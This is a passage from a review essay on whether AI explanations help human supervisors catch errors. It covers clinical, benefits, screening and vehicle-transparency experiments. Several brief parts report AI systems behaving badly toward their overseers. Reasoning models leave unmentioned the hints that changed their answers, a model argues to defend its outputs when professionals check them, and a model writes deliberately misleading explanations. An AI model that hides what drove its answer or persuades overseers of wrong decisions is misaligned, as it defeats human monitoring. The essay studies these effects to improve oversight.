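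Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from a biased model either. In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of the AI models. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They worked in hospitals in 13 US states and judged nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, deciding whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

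Explanations of a whole model have a better record of exposing such flaws, although the evidence is anecdotal. Bansal and colleagues cite a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and was built so that doctors could inspect the effect of each input separately. The doctors saw that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that the model had learned a spurious pattern. Presumably, patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who saw "asthma: −3" for one patient might have dismissed it, but the danger was obvious when the effect was shown as a general rule.

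This suggests a use for attributions that the experiments on single cases don't test. An asynchronous supervisor could add up the contributions over a month of decisions and check whether inputs that shouldn't matter, such as gender, affected them. Knowing that the model uses gender would be enough for her to decide whether to retrain or suspend it, without identifying the individual errors.

### Why some experiments found a benefit

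Pooled evidence gives little sign that explanations help in general. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with an explained AI than on their own, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its outputs made no significant difference. But an average over many tasks can hide large effects in a few of them, and the factory task may be one of those.

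Most of the benefit in the factory didn't depend on expertise, although most of the null results come from lay people. Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit boards to people recruited online, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, concludes that explanations can help novices in particular. Jabbour's clinicians were experts, and explanations failed to protect them.

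The kind of evidence an attribution highlights seems to explain the results better. A heat map over a circuit board marks a place where a component may be missing, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Looking at that place usually settles whether the AI's alarm is justified. When an attribution shows that a defendant's age raised his risk score, a supervisor can't judge the score by looking at his age. Lung lesions fall somewhere in between, because the radiologist can see the highlighted spot but may not know what it is, and the gain in d' was correspondingly small. Reviews are harder to fit into this account, since the reader can see all the evidence. But a few highlighted words of praise don't settle whether a review is positive if the complaint comes in the last sentence.

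The AI's accuracy matters too, because indiscriminately accepting more of its outputs helps more when more of them are right. Suppose explanations make people accept an extra 10% of the right outputs and an extra 10% of the wrong ones, and that every rejection reverses the output. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people accept 9 more right outputs and 1 more wrong one in every 100, so accuracy rises by 8 points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by only 2 points. In both cases, people have become no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This probably explains some of the positive findings in older research. In one study that Bansal and colleagues list, people detected fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI whose outputs were explained, but the AI alone detected them 87% of the time.

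### Supervisors who see only some of the cases

In these experiments, the factory workers had to approve or reject every board, and the other participants had to answer every question. A supervisor on the loop, by contrast, may open only a small share of the outputs, which reduces the benefit of even a very good explanation. Suppose she opens 50 of every 1,000 outputs at random and judges them as well as the factory workers did. She would stop 4.3% of the system's errors without heat maps and 4.8% with them.

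A supervisor would gain far more from information that helped her choose which outputs to open. An attribution can't do this if she sees it only after opening the case, but two other signals in these experiments could: the AI's confidence and its errors on similar past cases. In Bansal's sets of 50 reviews, the half in which the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight errors, so a supervisor with time for only half the reviews should read those. Software could also check every output for similar past cases that the AI got wrong, and send her the outputs that have two.

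Nobody in these experiments used the signals that way, and errors are much rarer in most real systems than in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. The neighbour signal gave no false alarms on 130 correct outputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the signal might flag three of them along with about 20 correct ones. A supervisor would have to open 23 cases to find three errors, but would most likely find none in 23 cases picked at random.

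## Judging reasons written by a language model

The benefits office could replace its table of points with a paragraph, so that instead of "three jobs in the past year: +12", the supervisor would read that the claimant's unstable work history raises concerns about undeclared income. She would probably find this easier to follow. But software calculates a feature attribution from the model, whereas a language model writes a rationale word by word, choosing text that plausibly comes next. It can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and this process doesn't guarantee that the paragraph describes what produced the answer.

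Some rationales only restate feature-attribution scores in words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turned another model's SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. They also tended to understand that model's reasoning much better, but this had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions. A supervisor can check such a story against the scores, but when a language model makes the decision itself, she usually has no scores to compare with its reasons.

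### Reasons written before and after the answer

A rationale can only have influenced the answer if the model wrote the rationale first. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict whether a pupil would pass a course, and told it to give the prediction before the explanation. The explanation therefore played no part in the prediction. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a chest X-ray system on doctors. That system likewise picks a diagnosis first, then writes a justification based on the diagnosis and the image.

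*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a system that worked in the opposite order. GPT-4 assessed competition proposals by writing step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, and finally a score, which was the probability that the proposal met the criterion. A language model generates each word from all the text so far, so the reasoning could affect the score. Lane and colleagues still warn that the steps are not a trace of how the model actually decided, and that a second run on the same proposal might produce a different score.

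Materials prepared by Marusich and colleagues suggest that the persuasiveness of a language model's explanation is a poor guide to whether its prediction is correct. They asked the model for a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive explanation of each case. The model made the same prediction under all three instructions in 56 of 58 cases for one task and 55 of 58 for the other. Between 24% and 33% of those predictions were wrong.

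Reasoning that comes before the answer can also leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions.

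These results are compatible, because a supervisor can learn much more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it leaves out. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that the haemorrhage tool relied on the scanner's mark, and that a tool relying on the mark would mention it a quarter of the time. If the reasoning mentions the mark, she has found a serious fault. If it doesn't, the chance that the tool relied on the mark falls only to about 16%.

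### A fluent case for a wrong decision

The fruit picker's payment shows what a supervisor can do with a rationale whose faithfulness she can't judge. The system suspended his payment by mistake. A language model might have defended the suspension in these six invented sentences:

| Sentence | Can she check it? | What she finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claimant has held three jobs in the past year. | Yes, in his employment record | True, and normal for a seasonal worker |
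| His income changed sharply between January and February. | Yes, in the payroll data | True, because his employer pays January's wages in February |
| He recently opened a new bank account. | Yes, in his file | True, with no explanation |
| Honest claimants rarely show all three of these signs at once. | Only with figures on past claims | No figures, and she has seen many honest seasonal workers who do |
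| The system gave careful weight to his ten years at the same address. | No | A statement about the model's workings |
| Suspension is therefore the only responsible course. | No | The decision again, in stronger words |

The last two sentences serve only to persuade. The first three are true, so a supervisor who checked only the facts would leave the suspension in place. The mistake is that the fourth sentence presents ordinary facts as evidence of fraud, and the explanation omits his occupation.

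A fact is evidence of fraud only if it is more common among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. Among seasonal workers, the first two facts presumably aren't, so they don't change the chance of fraud. Suppose that 5% of seasonal workers' claims are fraudulent, and that a new bank account appears in 20% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. The new account then raises the chance of fraud from 5% to about 9.5%. A supervisor who knows this should overrule the suspension, because there is still about a 90% chance that the man's claim is honest.

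She could also question the system, but it might only produce more argument. In *Persuasion Bombing*, a study summarised by Harvard's D^3 Institute, a model sometimes defended its answers when professionals tried to validate them. Looking up the man's occupation would serve her better.

### More persuasive text, same accuracy

Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations improve decisions, and whether it matters how persuasive they are. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass. Everyone saw the facts of each case and GPT-4o's prediction, generated in March 2025. A quarter of the people in each task saw nothing else. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person judged 20 cases and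 learned after each one whether they had been right.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses that more persuasive text would lower accuracy and raise reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Each condition had nearly 1,600 judgements, so a comparison of any two has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

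Reliance differed between conditions (p = 0.03), but not in the order the researchers expected. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A plain, reasonable-sounding explanation may therefore be riskier for a supervisor than an obviously exaggerated one.

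The researchers ran further analyses to find out why higher reliance hadn't raised accuracy. These were unplanned, so their results are tentative. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the gap was widest when they saw the prediction alone. Much of the extra reliance in the explanation conditions came from people following wrong predictions. In signal detection terms, people seem to have become worse at discriminating between right and wrong predictions, as well as more reluctant to overrule the AI.

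The accuracy result alone can't confirm that people became worse at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. If they relied on an AI of this quality slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would change too little for the experiment to detect. The separate count for wrong predictions is better evidence, but the experiment needs to be repeated with that count as the planned test.

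Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. People took much longer to answer after reading extremely persuasive text, even though the clock started only when the whole text was on the screen. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive text, but this difference was not significant.

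The participants were lay people working at a gate. They had two short lists of facts, so there was little chance they would know something the AI didn't. A supervisor who knows the subject might notice more.

### Experts who screened real proposals

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, involved people more like such supervisors. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care, making 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance to the next round. According to the earlier draft, 72 of the screeners were experts (staff, reviewers or affiliates of the organisation), and the rest were students and recent graduates.

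Each person worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation on each of five criteria, or with the recommendation and a rationale. Three criteria were factual, such as whether the team had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals.

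The draft gives the following rates of agreement with GPT-4. In the first column, screeners hadn't seen its recommendation, so the figures show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

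Rationales made a difference only in the last row, where screeners overrode 56% of GPT-4's rejections when they saw the recommendation alone and 44% when they also saw a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded about equally. A screener can look up whether a prototype exists, so a paragraph about it adds little. A coherent argument is more likely to sway her on whether a proposal is good enough, because she can't look that up.

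Fewer overrides would be an improvement if GPT-4's rejections were right. Proposals have no known right answer, so Lane and colleagues used the ratings of outside experts as their standard. By that standard, screeners with either kind of AI help chose better than those without, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. In the earlier draft's supplementary analysis, however, screeners with recommendations alone selected higher-quality proposals than those with rationales or no AI help.

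The 2025 paper also reports "concerning evidence" that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. That would be the most damaging kind of error in a competition, where one outstanding idea can matter more than many average ones. But the claim is tentative, and it depends on the outside experts' taste. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work is hard to measure even after somebody has carried it out. They also call GPT-4's 75% cut-off for recommending a pass somewhat arbitrary, and a lower one would have turned some rejections into passes.

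Time pressure may explain part of the result. Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each proposal, and GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons for each of the five criteria. Reading all of them would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting the proposal itself, which makes it tempting to rely on the rationales instead of the proposal.

The draft's data on mouse clicks offer some support for this. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. But these screeners, like the readers who opened source links, may already have been suspicious.

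De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas, arguing that rationales reduce independent checking. The MIT Solve results support that advice for criteria that call for judgement, but they give no reason to hide a short factual note such as "no prototype mentioned", which a screener can confirm in seconds.

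All of this took place at a gate. A supervisor at a switch would probably read the rationale first for each rejection she opened.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues could score errors more reliably because three experienced radiologists had decided what each X-ray showed. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each person judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they read more like a colleague's notes than typical chatbot text.

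Average accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed right and wrong suggestions separately. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people were right 7.3 percentage points less often with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less often than with a heat map alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its suggestions came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

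The radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Factual correctness is separate from both faithfulness and the correctness of the suggestion. An explanation can describe several real features of an image and still support the wrong diagnosis, just as the rationale about the fruit picker contained three true facts. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs), and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. Across all cases where the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was highly rated, people were 10.1 points more likely to accept the suggestion with a text explanation than with none.

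Poor explanations also did harm when the AI was right. In another case, it correctly suggested aspiration, but people did worse with its explanations than with the suggestion alone. Text did less harm than heat maps here, because readers tended to go along with the AI even when the text was bad.

Wrong suggestions usually came with less accurate explanations, so an inaccurate explanation was a sign that the suggestion might be wrong. People responded to this sign when they saw heat maps, but much less when they read text alone. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a lung is easier to notice than a wrong sentence in well-written medical prose.

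Text and heat maps together worked best when the explanation's quality matched the AI's correctness, meaning that a right suggestion came with good facts or a wrong one with bad facts. In these cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gain for combined explanations as 4.3 points.) The written rationale contributed to this benefit, since a heat map alone raised accuracy less. But a hospital can't select these cases in advance, because it would need to know which suggestions were wrong. In the mismatched cases, combined explanations appeared to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of significance, and overall the gains and losses cancelled out.

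The doctors' opinions would have misled a buyer. They rated text explanations highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about. They also thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both gave equally accurate suggestions. People spent 36 seconds on an image without an explanation and about seven seconds more with a text explanation.

### Reasons designed to deceive

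In these experiments, the model's explanations supported predictions it had actually made, some of which were wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) instead studied explanations that a language model had written to mislead people about news headlines. Marusich and colleagues cite the result that such explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones or no explanation. The deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than a wrong label without an explanation did.

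Danry and colleagues also found that people gave less credit to explanations whose logic was invalid. This fits Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that people caught more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A supervisor can therefore catch some bad arguments even if she doesn't know the facts. But checking the logic would not expose a flaw in the fruit picker's rationale, because its conclusion would be reasonable if honest claimants really did rarely show all three signs.

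The experiment shows how much wording can influence people who have no independent way to check what they read. A benefits office has less reason to worry about deliberate deception than about ordinary error, and its staff can consult a case file, which people reading headlines don't have.

### When reasons help

Explanations can give a supervisor grounds to intervene that the output alone would not reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not White, people overrode it more often. Those overrides went against the profit-maximising recommendation, so they count as correct interventions only if the researcher treats unfairness as an error.

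When their bonuses depended on repayment, the lenders in Chan's experiment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, explanations improved decisions by adding to what people already knew, yet people still undervalued them. That experiment studied explanations in general, not ones written by a language model, but it suggests that a written rationale could help a supervisor if it points her to something that complements her own knowledge.

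A single rationale rarely includes the best case against its own conclusion, so one option is to show supervisors arguments for both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge factual claims. People who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Having the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, though people still did no better than with the search engine.

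*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger result. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge couldn't read. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. That comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the debaters supplied information that the other judges lacked. Debate had a smaller advantage over a single model arguing for an assigned answer.

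The two experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Khan's judges had verified quotations to check, and each debater could attack the other's points. Si's readers saw two explanations side by side and had to decide for themselves which was better. In the fruit picker's case, a useful opposing argument would be based on his occupation and payday. A model could make that argument only if his file contained this information. Otherwise, it might invent a weaker excuse, and the supervisor would be comparing two fluent paragraphs that both lacked the relevant facts.

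Opposing arguments also take longer to read and could create doubt about sound decisions. Both experiments asked people to judge every question, so they are evidence about gates. Neither experiment tested this, but the office could also use opposing arguments to decide which cases to send to a supervisor on the loop. For instance, software could look for suspensions where the opposing argument cites a record that the original rationale left out, and put those at the top of her list.

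## Supervising automated systems in real time

People who oversee drones, ships or nuclear reactors often can't take their time over a written argument, as they could with a suspended payment, because the system keeps acting while they read. Transparency displays are meant for this kind of work and often present information as symbols and graphs that supervisors can take in quickly.

Many of these displays follow the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen. The model has three levels, and a display at a higher level normally includes the lower ones.

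| Level | What the operator learns | A robot that follows a squad of soldiers | Advice on which of two vehicles to send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goals and proposed actions | The robot's current resources, such as battery charge | The advised vehicle and how much each criterion counts |
| 2 | Reasoning | What the robot gives priority to as it follows the squad | Which vehicle scores better on each criterion |
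| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | What its choices will do to its resources later | How much traffic or weather will change each score |

The robot example comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of research on such displays. The choice between two vehicles comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia, which provide the most detailed evidence.

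### A choice between two vehicles

In these experiments, a student sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. She compares them on time to arrival, fuel consumption and discoverability (how easily a third party could detect the vehicle). Lower is better on all three. Each mission weights the criteria differently, and the right choice is in effect the vehicle that does better on criteria with more than half the total weight.

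In an invented mission, time and discoverability count for 45% each and fuel for 10%. A ground vehicle would take 30 minutes and an aerial vehicle 36. The ground vehicle also uses less fuel, but the aerial vehicle is harder to discover, so on these figures the ground vehicle wins 55 to 45. However, the map shows traffic that would add 14 minutes to the ground vehicle's trip, bringing it to 44. The aerial vehicle is then better on both time and discoverability, and wins 90 to 10.

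The system that advises the student can go wrong by leaving out the traffic or by miscalculating its effect:

| What the system adds for traffic | Ground vehicle's time on the display | Advised vehicle | Is the advice right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 minutes | Ground | No |
| 4 minutes | 34 minutes | Ground | No |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Aerial | Yes, despite the mistake |
| 14 minutes | 44 minutes | Aerial | Yes |

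A simple display shows only the advice and the weights, so the student has to work out the rest from the map. A fuller display adds a bar for each vehicle on each criterion, with every factor in the system's calculation shown above the bar. If the system left out the traffic, the map has a traffic symbol but the space above the ground vehicle's bar does not. If it added 4 minutes, the student can see a 4 on the graph and a 14 on the map.

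The researchers included some missions like the one in the third row, where the system makes a mistake but still gives the right advice. A student who rejected the advice whenever she found a mistake would have been wrong on those missions.

The fuller display can help an operator by saving her arithmetic and showing her where the system's figures depart from the map.

### Fewer needless rejections, but no more errors caught

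In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a fuller one. On each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to follow the advice or choose the other vehicle. The advice was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label showing the system's confidence in its advice. After each mission, students learned whether the advice and their own choice had been right.

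Tatasciore and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a "hit", so the table below converts their rates into H and F and reverses the sign of c.

| | No label, simple display | No label, fuller display | Label, simple display | Label, fuller display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Right advice rejected (F) | 15% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| d' | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
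| c | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Average time for a right choice | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(Tatasciore and colleagues averaged each student's own d' and c, so the average rates don't reproduce these values exactly.)

With the fuller display, students rejected right advice less often, but they rejected wrong advice about as often as with the simpler one. That is a clear improvement by the standard of H and F. Students also worked faster and reported a lower workload. If the rates without labels held for a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the fuller display would prevent 54 needless interventions per 1,000 outputs but catch only one more error.

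The rates imply that students chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the simple display and 86.5% with the fuller one. Both figures are well above the 75% they would have scored by always following the advice. However, the same students had been right about 83% of the time on 20 training missions without advice. Advice with the simple display seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate, although they were less practiced when they did the training missions.

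All of this is evidence about gates. No vehicle set off by default, and a student who didn't answer in time was marked wrong.

### Confidence labels

The labels described the system as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Students knew that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right that often. With the "highly confident" label, they rejected less of the advice, both when it was wrong (64%, compared with 74% for "somewhat confident") and when it was right (9%, compared with 13%). They could tell right advice from wrong about equally well with either label, as measured by d', but they were more inclined to accept advice labelled "highly confident" (c was 0.53, compared with 0.23). Students who saw labels did no better overall than students who didn't, because each label covered half of the missions and their effects roughly cancelled out.

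Students were right to be more reluctant to reject highly confident advice, because it was wrong less often. If missed errors and needless rejections were equally bad, students should have been even more reluctant to reject it. The standard formula gives a best c of about 0.2 for somewhat confident advice, which almost exactly matches the students' c, and about 1.2 for highly confident advice. But if a missed error were ten times as bad as a needless rejection, the best values would be about −1.0 and −0.1, and students would have been too reluctant to reject advice with either label.

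Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This rule worked well in the experiment because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, but with a system that is still right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, pilots would reject more right advice than wrong.

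The students had one task and had to answer every mission, so the labels couldn't help them decide where to look. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms helped in some experiments where people had a second task at the same time. A supervisor with many outputs to check and little time is in a similar position, so the null result doesn't show that confidence labels would be useless to her.

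### When the system is usually right

People check a system less when it has rarely been wrong, and a better display might counteract this. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with 193 people who each completed 120 missions. The system was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others. One version of the display showed each vehicle's final scores, and a fuller version also showed how the system had calculated them.

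With final scores alone, people made less use of right advice from the 65% system than from the 90% system. This difference disappeared with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues counted right advice as used only if a person accepted the right vehicle and also judged correctly whether the system's information was accurate, so their figures can't be converted directly into F.

The fuller display didn't solve the opposite problem, which is accepting wrong advice. When the system was 90% accurate, people accepted 35% of its wrong advice with the fuller display and 33% with final scores alone. When it was 65% accurate, they accepted only 24% with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people stopped examining the graphs closely when the system was usually right, but they didn't track where anyone looked.

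The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The difference between 24% and 35% was significant in a planned comparison, but a broader test of whether reliability mattered more with the fuller display was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90% system gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions per person, and its advice was wrong on only some of those. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the fuller display protected people from the mistakes of a system they had learned to trust, and many real systems are wrong far less than 10% of the time.

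People might study a display more carefully if they had asked to see it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let students choose between a simple and a fuller display on each mission, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment (73 students) and 43% in the second (88 students). In the second experiment, 21 students never opened it, although it took only a click. Students in the first experiment opened it more often for missions they thought were difficult, but not significantly more often when a wrong choice would cost them a larger part of their bonus.

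Students who could choose between the simple and fuller displays were no better at telling right advice from wrong (measured by d') than students who had either display all the time. The fuller display had no significant overall effect on d' in these two experiments, which may be why letting students choose didn't help. Practice also seems to matter, since in the second experiment students with the fuller display had a higher d' than students with the simple one in the last block of 50 missions, but not in the first.

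These students had to decide on every mission and still left the fuller display closed more than half the time. A supervisor who isn't prompted to decide would presumably open it less often.

### Do comparable figures explain the benefit?

The vehicle displays have a more consistent record than most of the feature attributions and written rationales in other experiments. A plausible reason is that they show quantities the operator can compare directly with the task. She can check a 4 on the graph against a 14 on the map, much as the factory workers could check a heat map against the circuit board.

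Response times support this explanation. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people took an average of 18.0 seconds to choose correctly when they saw only final scores and 13.5 seconds when they also saw the calculation. Seeing the calculation made them faster, presumably because they could compare it with the map one item at a time instead of redoing the whole sum.

But the evidence goes against the expectation that comparable figures also help people catch errors. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments with this task. On average, the fuller display improved d', speed, workload and trust. d' improved because people accepted more right advice, but they didn't reject significantly more wrong advice. Perhaps confirming that everything matches is easier than noticing a missing symbol. If so, ordinary software could compare the factors on the map with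 those in the calculation and highlight any that are missing.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no graphs, graphs of the final scores, or graphs that also showed the calculation. Every student did 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without, which separated the effect of the graphs from the effect of the advice. If graphs help because people can read off the quantities they need, they should also help people who choose without advice.

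Without advice, graphs did not detectably improve students' accuracy, which was 86% with them. With advice, graphs raised accuracy to 91%. This contrast comes from separate planned comparisons, but a direct test of whether the effect of the graphs depended on the advice was not significant (p = 0.28). Students also judged the graphs' accuracy correctly slightly more often without advice (94% of the time) than with it (93%), which suggests that a recommendation makes people look a little less carefully.

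Comparable figures therefore seem to help operators mainly by letting them confirm good advice quickly. This saves time and prevents needless interventions, but a supervisor whose job is to catch rare and serious errors needs other help more.

### A contrary result

In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), more transparency made people managing several uninhabited vehicles worse at telling right advice from wrong. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants rejected less of the wrong advice and became more biased towards agreeing with the system. The pooled analysis can't have included this result, because all four of the earlier experiments in it found a higher d' with the fuller display. The analysis shows how well one research group's task and display have worked, but its findings may not apply to transparency in general.

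The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that account. It lists the Bhaskara experiment in its references but reports that no study found decisions becoming less accurate. The 2024 paper's description of the experiment as a negative result is probably reliable, because Shayne Loft is an author of both. The review could also be right, because people who accept more advice from a system that is usually right can make more right choices overall while their d' falls.

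The same caution applies to a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023). According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on automation, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

### Operators who watch a system that acts by default

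Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields published up to the start of 2021. In six, participants answered proposals. In five, they supervised a system and could step in, and in the other six they only watched. The experiments from transport and control rooms include all three kinds of task:

| Setting | What participants did | Gate or switch | Effect of more transparency |
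| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated air traffic control | Accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart | Gate | Fewer conflicts between aircraft |
| Airline pilots handling diverted flights from the ground | Checked recommended landing sites | Gate | Less checking of the recommendations |
| Uninhabited aircraft | Watched, and steered away from hazards | Switch | Better awareness, lower workload and faster evasive action |
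| Robot on a track | Watched, and put it back when it strayed | Switch | Higher workload and no better performance |
| Licensed nuclear operators with automated components | Ran the plant and responded to faults | Switch for the automated parts | Faster responses and more deviations detected |
| Licensed nuclear operators with an automated start-up | Watched, and intervened when necessary | Switch | Fewer deviations detected |
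| Self-driving cars | Only watched | Neither | No interventions to measure |

Overall, van de Merwe and colleagues see a moderately positive effect on people who supervise and can step in. But this assessment is based on five papers, one of which reports the nuclear experiments, whose results conflict. Across the review, only four studies used people with expertise in the field, and some had as few as ten participants.

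Tatasciore and colleagues cite several studies with experts that generally support transparency, including a 2024 study of ship navigation by van de Merwe and others. They also take from the ship study a warning about decisions under time pressure. Pharmer and colleagues used a ship-collision task too, but with students who received advice on which way to turn. In their first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the advice took into account the distance between the ships, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions. They followed the advice more often and steered more safely than students in an earlier experiment.

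The explanation may not have caused this. The system in the earlier experiment hadn't taken the collision rules into account, so the new students received different advice as well as a better description of it. They may have followed the advice more often because it fitted the rules they had just learned. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added confidence estimates to the advice and found no benefit. The students steered the ship themselves, so neither experiment tested supervision of a ship that steers itself by default.

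The nuclear plant experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) come closest to the case of a supervisor deciding whether to intervene. In two of them, automation controlled individual components while operators ran the plant. The more transparent displays placed information about what the automation was doing beside the component it controlled, and one version also gave spoken feedback. With these displays, operators found the work less complex, reacted faster to faults and noticed more deviations in the plant.

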